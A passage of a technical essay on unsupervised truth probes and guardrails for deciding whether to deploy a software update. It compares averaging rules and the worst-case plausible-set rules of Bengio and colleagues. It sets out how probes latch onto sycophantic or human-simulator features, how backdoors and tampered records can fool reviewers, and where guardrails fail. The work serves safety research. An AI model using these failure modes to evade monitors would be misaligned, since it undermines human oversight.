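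In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can achieve the best possible loss without any connection to truth. Questions can be divided into two groups by any rule, such as whether they have an even number of letters. A probe can then give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of each question in one group, and do the reverse in the other. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term of the loss is zero. The smaller of the two is always 0, so the confidence term is also zero. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be turned into another with the same loss and any desired set of verdicts.

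The likelihood from consistency in the weighting formula can therefore be the same for every candidate and cancel out. The result then depends on which feature the training procedure favors. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems don't show that training finds such arbitrary probes, or that a linear probe can express them. The evidence for both comes from experiments.

In one of these, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They trained probes from 50 random starting points. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the level of chance, and many of the probes instead separated the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt contained a random opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.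 (They may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

In the experiment closest to the human simulator problem, the task is to identify the topic of a text. The prompt opens with examples in which Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It includes no opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the probes found by contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points. Labels on other topics would hardly have helped tell the two groups apart.

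Other methods did better in that test, including one that takes the direction along which the activations vary most. But on ordinary data, this method and contrast-consistent search agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would, which suggests that the consistency requirement has little effect. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's claim that there are few truth-like features. To predict text from the internet, a model would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so stricter consistency tests might not exclude them either.

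### Weighting by agreement

Another label-free approach is to trust the probes that agree with the others. Dawid and Skene devised a method for doing this with human observers in 1979, and *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language models. The adapted method assumes that each question has one right answer, that each model gives this answer with a fixed but unknown probability, called its reliability, and that the models err independently.

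The calculation starts with a guess, such as a reliability of 0.6 for everyone. From the reliabilities, it works out how probable each answer to each question is. It then sets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers that the model gave, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. For yes-no questions, a model with reliability $\pi$ gets the weight

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

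so one model with a reliability of 0.9 (a weight of 2.2) outvotes five models with 0.6 (0.4 each).

This can work well. Rozza and colleagues tested nine small models on 1,560 questions, using each model's distribution over eight sampled answers. Their method reached an accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 63.0% for a majority vote, 71.4% for the distributions weighted equally, 75.0% for the best single model and 76.2% for the same method with reliabilities taken from labels. When at least one model's main answer was right but that answer wasn't the clear favourite, the method still found it 55.5% of the time, against 6.2% for a majority vote.

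The method is dangerous for truth probes because it assumes independent errors. Suppose the three candidates with high scores for the software update all track what a reviewer would believe, while the fourth is the direct reading. On 100 hard questions, the three always agree with each other, and the fourth departs from them on 20. The method then estimates the accuracy of the three at 0.98, its upper limit, and that of the fourth at about 0.8, even if the fourth is right every time. If we count the four verdicts on the update as weighted votes, the combined weight in favour of "safe" is $3 \times 3.89 - 1.39 \approx 10.3$, or a probability above 0.9999. The method can't distinguish a shared error from reliability, and more unlabelled questions of the same kind would only strengthen the result.

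In the experiment, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Rozza and colleagues added a shared wrong answer to their model of how errors arise, but this lowered accuracy by about half a point. The resulting probabilities were also much too high, averaging 99.1% for answers that were right 76.9% of the time.

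Rozza and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers can determine the reliabilities, but their proof needs at least three possible answers, so it doesn't cover yes-no questions. With only "true" and "false", changing every reliability from $\pi$ to $1-\pi$ and swapping the two answers throughout fits the data equally well. Even with more possible answers, a solution that fits better can be less accurate. When the researchers used one answer per model and started from reliabilities of 0.3, the calculation reached a solution that fit the answers better than their usual one but was right only about 9% of the time.

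Dawid and Skene's method also doesn't quite fit the question about candidates. It assumes that each source is right part of the time, whereas the weights on the four candidates are probabilities that a given candidate is the right one. A human simulator may be very accurate on ordinary questions and still not be the direct reading.

### Weighted sums of 128 or 256 probes

Canavan and colleagues tested weighting on a larger scale. They hoped that even if the most prominent feature in a model's activations isn't truth, one of many features might be, so they combined 128 or 256 probes. In one version, the probes were random directions in the activations. In the other, they were principal components, which are the directions along which the activations for a statement's "true" and "false" versions differ most, then second most, and so on.

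They tried two kinds of weights. For consensus weights, they added the probes one at a time. A probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but it doesn't favour the more accurate ones. The other weights came from an easy task with known answers, which was to say which of two numbers is larger. Each probe's weight was proportional to

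$$e^{(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)/0.1}$$

with the AUROC measured on the easy task. A probe with 0.9 gets 55 times the weight of one at chance. That is less selective than it sounds, because if the other 255 probes were all at chance, the good one would have only 18% of the total weight.

The main comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. In the sycophancy test, they mentioned in the prompt that a professor had given that solution's answer. In the other two tests, they added extra punctuation to the solution or rewrote it in the past or future tense. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy in the sycophancy test. Most lost less than 5 points with the extra punctuation and less than 2 with the changed tense. They think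 this is probably because a professor's opinion is more prominent in the model's activations than the form of the text.

Two further datasets also had competing features. On LIAR, a set of political statements, nearly every method followed political leaning, whatever the prompt asked for. Only the ensembles of principal components avoided this when the prompt asked about accuracy. In Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, some prompts asked whether a comment was toxic and others whether it was sexually explicit. Even when the prompt asked about explicitness, the results of nearly all methods matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The only exception was a prompting method that feeds the model's own earlier answers back to it as examples. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter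 account of the same work, therefore describes the gains from ensembles as occasional but not reliable.

The success on LIAR suggests that a direction for accuracy was present among the principal components and that a weighted sum could recover it. The failure on Civil Comments is harder to interpret because the right direction may have been missing, or the weights may have given it too little influence.

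The mix of training examples also mattered. Compared with training on an even mix of right and wrong mathematics solutions, contrast-consistent search and the single principal component did as well or better when all the solutions were wrong, but considerably worse when all were right. Someone who unknowingly trains a probe mostly on correct work could therefore get a poor candidate from a method that did well on balanced data.

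Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to measure overconfidence on political value claims mixed in with mathematics solutions. They calculated the share of the total variance in the scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if scores on both kinds of statement have the same distribution, and it would approach 100% for a method that gave all value claims a middling score. No method without access to the true labels reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search partly learned to tell mathematics from politics, while the prompting method that reuses its own answers labelled all the liberal claims as correct. The principal components with weights from the easy task weren't particularly good even at the mathematics.

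Canavan and colleagues found these failures because they had labels to check against. In real use, the questions that matter would have no labels, and a method could keep failing unnoticed. A second attempt to combine the two sources of evidence, by training a single probe on both the consistency loss and the easy labels, wasn't reliable either.

All the ensembles in these experiments were weighted sums. Canavan and colleagues didn't test a rule that lets one plausible probe block an action, or a report of the lowest and highest probabilities, so we can't tell from their results whether either would have handled a prominent but irrelevant feature better.

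## Averaging the weighted probabilities

Once each candidate has a weight, the most obvious way to get a single answer is to average. The linear average is the ordinary weighted mean of the probabilities:

$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

For the software update, this is $0.4 \times 0.97 + 0.3 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.88$. The logarithmic average is the weighted mean of the log-odds, turned back into a probability:

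$$\ln\frac{p_{\log}}{1-p_{\log}} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The four log-odds are 3.48, 2.75, 2.20 and −0.85, and their weighted mean is 2.57. That corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. (In terms of odds this is a weighted geometric mean, so many authors call the method geometric pooling.)

The two averages differ by only 0.05, but that can reverse a decision. At $L = 9$, the decision threshold of 0.90 lies between them. Deploying then has an expected value of $0.88 - 0.12 \times 9 = -0.20$ under the linear average and about +0.29 under the logarithmic average. The two averages lead to opposite decisions for any $L$ between 7.3 and 13.1. If a reliable review is available at a price of 0.2, review is the best option under both averages at $L = 9$, and the best option differs only for $L$ between 1.7 and 2.8.

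Almost all of the difference comes from the fourth candidate. Without it, the averages would be 0.944 and 0.950.

### One right candidate, or several readings of one quantity

The linear average follows from the law of total probability if exactly one candidate is right:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_i P(i \text{ is right}) \times P(\text{safe} \mid i \text{ is right})$$

The first factor is the weight $w_i$. The second equals $p_i$ if we would adopt the right candidate's probability and ignore the rest once we knew which candidate was right. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the same situation with experts. One expert gives calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing their numbers. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a similar rationale for averaging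 statistical forecasts when one member of the group is the best but nobody knows which.

The logarithmic average treats the candidates as readings of the same quantity, each with some error, like several thermometers in one room. Log-odds are a natural scale for this because they add when independent pieces of evidence are combined, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets the method as averaging the experts' evidence. A very confident reading therefore has a large effect on the average. If the first candidate's probability rose from 0.97 to 0.999999, the logarithmic average would rise from 0.93 to 0.999, but the linear average would rise only from 0.88 to 0.89.

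The assumption that one candidate is right fits rival truth features better, because the probes measure different quantities. Averaging the log-odds of the direct reading and the human simulator is more like averaging a thermometer reading with a barometer reading.

The fit isn't perfect, because all four may be wrong. Adding a fifth hypothesis to the formula covers this case. If there is a 10% chance that all the probes are irrelevant, and half of all such updates are safe, the linear average falls from 0.88 to 0.84.

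Some probes measure the same quantity, such as probes for one feature that differ only in their training examples. We can take the logarithmic average within each group of such probes and the linear average across groups. If the first three candidates for the update all measure one feature, their logarithmic average is 0.950. The linear average of this and the fourth candidate, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.885, which is still below the threshold of 0.90.

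### The case for the logarithmic average

Statisticians and philosophers have mostly studied averaging as a way to combine people's opinions. In *Combining Probability Distributions*, Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed the early work on experts who each express their uncertainty about a quantity in numbers. The logarithmic average has a strong defence in this setting. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the linear average can be justified as fair but not as a good use of evidence.

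Their main argument is that when new evidence arrives that everyone interprets in the same way, it shouldn't matter whether the experts update on it before or after someone combines their opinions. Otherwise, a person who controls when the evidence comes out can influence the result. The logarithmic average has this property, called external Bayesianity. Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that it is the only method that does under certain technical conditions, although Dietrich and List don't find all the conditions needed for uniqueness compelling.

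Suppose a security scan passes 90% of safe updates and 30% of unsafe ones, and our update passes. This triples the odds that the update is safe. The logarithmic average becomes 0.975 whether we average the candidate probabilities before or after adjusting for the scan result. The linear average becomes 0.957 if we average first, but 0.939 if we adjust each candidate first and keep the weights fixed.

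However, if one candidate is right, the weights shouldn't stay fixed. The first candidate gave the scan an 88% chance of passing, and the fourth gave it only 48%, so the pass is also evidence against the fourth. Bayes' rule lowers the fourth's weight from 0.10 to 0.06, and with the new weights the linear average is 0.957 in both orders. The objection therefore applies to weights that express an expert's general competence, but not to weights that are probabilities of being the right candidate. Even for experts, the linear average can be defended. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) derives it from Bayes' theorem, under a further consistency condition, for a decision maker who has specified only the average opinion to expect from each expert.

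The logarithmic average has its own problem, since its result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose the first three candidates assign 90% of the risk to an accidental bug and 10% to a deliberate backdoor, while the fourth swaps these percentages. If we apply the method to three outcomes (safe, bug and backdoor) and rescale the results to sum to 1, the probability of safety rises from 0.929 to 0.939, even though each candidate's probability of safety is unchanged. At $L = 14$, this increase would reverse the decision. The linear average is 0.88 either way.

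Dietrich and List recommend neither average when the experts have separate private information. If three experts start from a low probability and each reaches 0.9 on different evidence, their combined evidence supports a probability above 0.9. The right method is then to multiply and correct for the shared starting point. Multiplying the four candidates' odds, starting from 50/50, would give the update a 0.9995 probability of being safe. That would be a serious mistake here because all four probes read the same model's activations. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) proves a related result for repeated numerical estimates. Multiplication is exactly right if the estimates' errors are independent, but if they share a bias, more estimates increase confidence in a wrong answer.

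Practical results don't settle the choice either. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied that on Metaculus, a forecasting site, averaging log-odds beats averaging probabilities on yes-no questions. One of them also simulated calibrated experts who observe the same process at different times. Averaging log-odds did better there too, because the more extreme forecasts tend to come from experts who observed the process later and know more. But *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that averaging probabilities is the most widely used method and often outperforms more sophisticated ones. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no method suits every occasion.

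Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PRESENT*, combined five language models by adding up the log-probabilities they gave to each answer of a multiple-choice question. This ranks the answers in the same order as an equally weighted logarithmic average. Across seven benchmarks, the method averaged 80.3% accuracy with a group of smaller models, compared with 78.8% for a majority vote, and 86.7% with a group of larger ones, compared with 86.4%. Xiong and colleagues didn't test a linear average, so these results aren't evidence that the logarithmic one is better. Their models were also all answering the same question, so it is more plausible to treat their probabilities as several readings of one thing than it is for rival truth features. On questions where no more than three of the five models agreed, the method was right only a little over half the time, although at least one model was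 right about 90% of the time.

### How far the linear average can fall behind

The linear average comes with a guarantee about its log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts equal to $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If the update is unsafe, the log loss is $-\ln 0.12 = 2.12$ for the linear average and $-\ln 0.70 = 0.36$ for the fourth candidate.

The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let $P_j(x)$ be the probability that candidate $j$ gave to the outcome $x$. The average is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

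$$P_{\text{lin}}(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x) \ge w_j P_j(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\ln P_{\text{lin}}(x) \le -\ln P_j(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w_j}$$

The average's loss therefore exceeds that of any candidate with weight $w_j$ by at most $\ln(1/w_j)$, which is 2.3 for a weight of 0.1 and 0.9 for a weight of 0.4. The logarithmic average has no such limit. In the example where the first candidate gives 0.999999, the logarithmic average would have a loss of 6.7 if the update proved unsafe, which is 6.3 more than the fourth candidate's. A more confident first candidate would widen the gap.

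The linear average of the risks is never lower than any one candidate's weight times the risk it assigns. The fourth candidate alone contributes $0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.07$ to the estimated risk. At $L = 99$, where deploying requires a risk below 0.01, that rules out deployment even if the other three candidates assign the update zero risk.

The outcome $x$ can also be a whole sequence of answers, as in the derivation in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023). The 2.3 then limits the total over all questions, if Bayes' rule updates the weights after each revealed answer. A single unsafe update would raise the fourth candidate's weight from 0.10 to 0.58, so the average soon follows whichever candidate predicts best. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) gives a similar bound that holds for every sequence of outcomes, so it doesn't depend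 on any candidate being right.

If the weights stay fixed, the gap can recur on every question. Suppose 100 updates all get the same four scores as ours, and 70 of them are unsafe, as the fourth candidate predicts. The average's total loss then exceeds the fourth candidate's by 91 with fixed weights, but by at most 2.3 if the weights are updated.

Frozen weights are the usual position for truth probes because nobody can supply labels for the questions that matter. Rozza and colleagues also froze their weights before testing, after estimating them from unlabelled answers. The guarantee then limits the damage on each question but doesn't stop it from adding up. (It also gives no protection if developers train an AI system to raise the average, which can change the activations that the probes read.)

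### The same 0.88 from agreement and from disagreement

A reader who sees only the linear average can't tell the original update from one that all four candidates rate at 0.88. Adding the entropy of the average doesn't help, because it depends only on the average. *CUSP* (2026), a system that combines several models with equal weights, uses this entropy as its measure of collective uncertainty. The logarithmic average also hides the disagreement, since four candidates at 0.93 would give the same result as the original four.

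A Bayesian can reply that, for a one-off choice, the average leaves out nothing important. The expected value of deploying is linear in the probability, so averaging the probabilities gives the same result as averaging the expected values. At $L = 9$, deploying is worth 0.70, 0.40, 0 and −6.0 under the four candidates. The weighted mean of these values is −0.20, which is also what deploying is worth if all four candidates give 0.88. If $L$ already reflects how bad an unsafe update would be, preferring one of these cases to the other means counting the same risk differently depending on where it comes from.

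This argument is sound, but it takes the weights as given. With the other three weights kept in proportion, the original update would be worth deploying at $L = 9$ if the fourth candidate's weight were below 0.069 instead of 0.1. A difference of 0.6 bits in description length would lower the weight that far, and no available measure of a probe's simplicity is that precise. When all four candidates give 0.88, by contrast, the weights don't matter. The Bayesian can also average over uncertainty about the weights, and if their expected values are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer is still 0.88. But this requires a defensible probability for each possible set of weights, which may be no easier to find than the weights.

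The spread also matters if further checks are possible. Suppose we could find out which candidate is right before deciding whether to deploy at $L = 9$. We would deploy if it were the first or second, for an expected gain of $0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.40$. Without the check, we wouldn't deploy and would get 0. The check is therefore worth up to 0.40 for the original update, but it is worth nothing when all four candidates give 0.88. A reliable review of the update itself would be equally valuable in both cases, so the average is enough to decide whether to carry out that review.

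When language models disagreed, Xiong and colleagues asked them the disputed questions again, once with the answers in reverse order and once with only the two leading answers. Including the new responses raised accuracy on these questions from 54.9% to 58.9% for the smaller models and from 53.1% to 57.5% for the larger ones. A classifier trained to pick the most trustworthy model helped less, even with access to the new responses. For truth probes, though, rewording the question might not be the right check, because a human simulator could be just as stable under rewording as the direct reading.

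The same error can also affect many decisions. Suppose a company faces 100 updates, each with the original four scores, and $L$ is 5, so the linear average favours deploying every one. The expected total is +28, the same as if all candidates gave 0.88 for each update. If all candidates give 0.88 and the updates fail independently, about 12 will be unsafe and the total will rarely be far below zero. With the original scores, there is a 10% chance that the fourth candidate is right, in which case about 70 will be unsafe and the total will be around −320. Someone who cares only about the expected total should still be indifferent between the two cases. But a company that could survive 12 failures and not 70 has to know about the disagreement, and it can't simply add up the values of 100 separate decisions.

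If the company learned whether each update was safe before deciding on the next, and the first proved unsafe, the average for the second would fall from 0.88 to 0.56 and the company would stop deploying. It would deploy all 100 if failures stayed hidden, as they might with a backdoor that fools the reviewers.

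## Acting on the most cautious plausible candidate

The linear average puts the risk that the software update is unsafe at 12%, but the risk is 70% if the fourth candidate is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, illustrate this problem with a committee of wise people. The members' theories fit the data equally well, and one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If their estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm are averaged, a mistaken majority may outweigh a correct member who predicts harm. Acting on the highest estimate avoids this, because it can't be lower than the correct member's estimate.

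In a large committee, though, someone will object to almost anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is cautious but still plausible, and give two rules for finding one.

### The product rule and the plausible set

In their setup, each theory gives probabilities for what people will observe and for harm. For the update, a theory is the claim that a particular candidate is the right one, the observations are trusted labels, and harm means the update is unsafe. The four candidates give probabilities of harm of 0.03, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.70. A guardrail checks each action before it runs and blocks it if the cautious theory's probability of harm is above a limit. In terms of the stakes table, this limit is $1/(L+1)$, or 0.10 for $L = 9$.

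The product rule multiplies each candidate's weight by its probability of harm, picks the candidate with the largest product, and uses that candidate's probability of harm. For the update, the products are 0.012, 0.018, 0.020 and 0.070, so the rule picks the fourth candidate and gives a risk of 0.70. If the fourth candidate's weight were below 0.03, with the other weights kept in proportion, the rule would pick the third candidate and give a risk of 0.10.

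Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source and that no two theories predict exactly the same distribution of observations. With enough data, the true theory then has more weight than any other, so another theory can have a higher product of weight and probability of harm only if its probability of harm is higher.

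How soon this happens depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. If the direct reading and the human simulator predict the same labels, the true theory may never take the lead. In the earlier example with two candidates, the simulator (weight 32/33) gave an update a 0.97 probability of being safe, and the direct reading (weight 1/33) gave it 0.05. Multiplying each candidate's weight by its probability that the update is unsafe gives 0.0291 for the simulator and 0.0288 for the direct reading. The product rule therefore picks the simulator and puts the risk at 0.03, although the risk is 0.95 if the direct reading is right.

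The other rule only needs the true theory to stay in contention. It lists the theories from the heaviest to the lightest and keeps the $n$th one if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

where $\alpha$ is a cutoff between 0 and 1. The theories that pass form the plausible set, and the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm in that set. For our candidates, the ratios of $w_n$ to the running total are 1, 0.43, 0.22 and 0.10.

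| Cutoff $\alpha$ | Plausible set | Worst-case probability of safety | Deploying beats not deploying if $L$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | All four candidates | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.15 | First three | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0.30 | First two | 0.94 | 15.7 |
| 0.50 | First only | 0.97 | 32.3 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.15 moves the worst-case probability of safety from 0.30 to 0.90. At 0.15, the rule is slightly less cautious than the linear average, which is 0.88 and still gives the fourth candidate some influence. At $L = 8$, for example, this worst-case rule leads to deployment and the average does not.

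Cohen and Hutter earlier proposed a similar set in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They add theories, starting with the heaviest, until the total weight exceeds a chosen share. A share of 95% would include all four candidates, while 85% would include only the first three.

### How low the cutoff has to be

Let $w^*$ be the true theory's prior, meaning its weight before any data arrive. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

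$$\alpha < \delta\, w^*$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the plausible set contains the true theory at every moment from then on. The highest probability of harm in the set is then never below the true one. This result doesn't need independent observations or a fixed source, so it still holds if the kind of question changes over time.

This is because data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by the true theory's weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from, because the price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, buying the share, waiting for that moment and selling it then would be profitable on average. So, with at least 95% probability, the true theory always keeps at least a twentieth of its prior weight. Any theory whose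 weight is at least $\alpha$ is in the plausible set, because the running total never exceeds 1.

With a prior of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the cutoff has to be below 0.005. All four candidates for the update are then in the set, and the rule uses 0.30.

Suppose the running weights are priors, and three more updates with the same four scores all prove safe. Each safe update favours the first three candidates over the fourth by about 3 to 1. The fourth candidate's weight falls to about 0.0035, and that candidate leaves the set. If the fourth candidate were right, three safe updates in a row would have a probability of $0.3^3 = 0.027$, so dropping it is within the 5% chance of error that $\delta$ allows.

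Nobody can look up the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory is true, so one has to decide how small a prior is still worth protecting. This protection is more demanding when the list of candidates is long. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, the same $\delta$ requires a cutoff below about 0.00005, and a candidate leaves the set only after losing roughly 95% of its initial weight. The length of the list matters a great deal for a worst-case rule, because an update has to satisfy nearly all 1,024 probes until evidence rules most of the candidates out, though Burns thought that a list this long would make little difference.

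Bengio and colleagues also prove a version of the product rule for changing conditions, but it divides the largest product by $\delta w^*$. For the update, that gives $0.070/0.005 = 14$, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. Here there are ten arms, and each arm has or lacks each of ten features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each reward also includes random noise. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, all equally likely at the start, and the agent learns about the list from its rewards.

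If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the expected reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

At each step, a guardrail removed every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. If no arms were left, the episode ended. The researchers compared guardrails that used the product rule, the plausible-set rule and the average over all theories, with a guardrail that knew the true theory as a benchmark.

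Using the average led to no explosions when the limit was low, but frequent explosions when it was higher. The average also generally earned less than the benchmark. But even the benchmark had many explosions when the limit was 0.1, because the limit applies to each step separately. Taking a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The results for the plausible-set rule depended heavily on the cutoff:

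- With a cutoff near 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. This was true even when the limit was fairly high. The product rule was similarly cautious.
- With a cutoff near 1, the rule rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more, up to the point where early explosions cost it too many turns.
- With cutoffs in between, the rule did about as well as the average. Sometimes it had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

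These results are less encouraging than the theorem. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing at cutoffs above about 0.001. The rule therefore had no guarantee at the intermediate cutoffs where it did about as well as the average.

In a separate run, the agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, so that the researchers could compare the worst-case estimates with the true risks. For larger cutoffs, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 0.5, the estimates at large cutoffs were usually too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, where underestimating the risk matters less.

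### Harm that occurs and harm on record

The strongest argument for a plausible set comes from a passage by Bengio and colleagues on how people record harm. They consider two theories that differ only in whether they count harm that occurs or harm that the records show. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the recording process fails, the theory of recorded harm predicts the faulty record better, so weight moves towards the wrong theory, possibly a lot of it.

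This is almost the same problem as distinguishing the direct reading from the human simulator. The faulty record corresponds to the doctored camera in the vault.

A plausible set doesn't have to pick one theory. If the cutoff is low enough, the set almost certainly contains both theories until the first recording failure. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. In the example with two candidates, any cutoff up to 0.03 keeps the direct reading in the set, so the rule judges the update by that reading's 0.05 rather than the linear average of 0.94.

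This protection can disappear after a few mistakes. In the earlier example, one wrong label from reviewers raised the odds in the simulator's favour to 288 to 1, which lowers the direct reading's weight from 0.03 to 0.0035. With a cutoff of 0.02, the direct reading drops out of the set, and the worst-case probability of safety rises from 0.05 to 0.97. With a cutoff of 0.0015, which $\delta = 0.05$ requires here, the direct reading stays in the set after one such label but not after two. The theorem doesn't cover these mistakes, because it assumes that the observations come from the true theory.

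It also assumes that someone has already found a theory of actual harm to put on the list. A co-author who introduced the work in a forum post of the same title (2024) agreed that this is probably the hard part, since estimating harm may require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But the plausible-set rule does make the task easier, because the direct reading only has to be somewhere on the list and nobody has to identify it.

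In a July 2026 follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe a design that tries to separate facts from claims in the training data. Most text enters the data as a record that somebody made a claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable, and the system has to estimate the probability that it is. The researchers expect the system to give true facts more weight because a single fact can explain what many people say in many different contexts. They say this premise needs testing, and they acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The premise could fail in the vault example, where everyone who watches the doctored video would make the same false claim.

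### When the right theory is missing

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on a forum, argues that satisfying this assumption is most of the difficulty. If the true theory is missing, the theorem guarantees nothing. Checking that it is present means checking that the system's model of the world is good enough, which is much of what people wanted the guarantee to establish.

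Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. As the tosses accumulate, the weights swing between the theories, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each one infinitely often. The 70% theory will therefore sometimes drop out of the plausible set. If heads means harm, the highest remaining probability of harm is then 30%, below the true 50%.

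More data can even make matters worse. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports simulations of systems with three components, each of which works 60% of the time. A statistical model fitted to data gave a lower limit on how often all three would work at once. When the model had the right form, the limit was correct in 94% to 96% of runs. In another case, the model was wrong in a way that no method looking only at single components and pairs could have detected. The limit was then correct in 36% of runs with 250 observations and in 1% of runs with 2,000. This shows how a larger sample can increase confidence in a wrong answer, although the simulations didn't test a worst-case rule over several theories.

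Adding the hypothesis that all the probes are irrelevant helps the average more than a worst-case rule. This hypothesis gives a 50% chance of safety, and including it lowered the linear average only slightly, to 0.84. In a worst-case rule with a low cutoff, it would cap every update's probability of safety at 0.5, whatever the probes showed, so the rule would never approve an update with $L$ above 1.

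Worst-case rules do better when the right theory is on the list but has the wrong weight. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested this on a bandit with two arms, which pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 0.7 arm also sometimes incurs a penalty of 1,000. One agent averaged over the two kinds of world using a prior, while the other judged each arm by the kind of world in which it does worse. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

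| Chance that the world is risky | Averaging agent's prior for this | Catastrophe rate, averaging | Catastrophe rate, worst-case | Median regret, averaging | Median regret, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.650 | 0.040 | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.4 | 39.6 |

With a good prior in a mostly risky setting, both agents did equally well. With a very bad prior, the averaging agent had a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The bottom row shows the regret caused by caution in a mostly safe setting. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices.

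The second row supports using a worst-case rule when nobody trusts the weights, as with truth probes. But this agent gave no weights to the safe and risky worlds, so there was no cutoff. A plausible set with a cutoff of 0.05 would initially have excluded the risky world, whose prior was only 1%, and so lost the protection.

### Vetoes by bad probes

Under a worst-case rule, a single plausible candidate can block an action, even if that candidate is only reacting to unusual formatting. Suppose that each of 20 probes wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of safe updates, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one raises a false alarm on a given safe update is

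$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

so the rule blocks nearly two-thirds of safe updates. With 1,024 such probes, it would block practically all of them. To keep the overall rate at 5% with 20 probes, each one could have a false-alarm rate of only 0.26%. Achieving that by making the probes slower to raise an alarm would also make them miss more unsafe updates.

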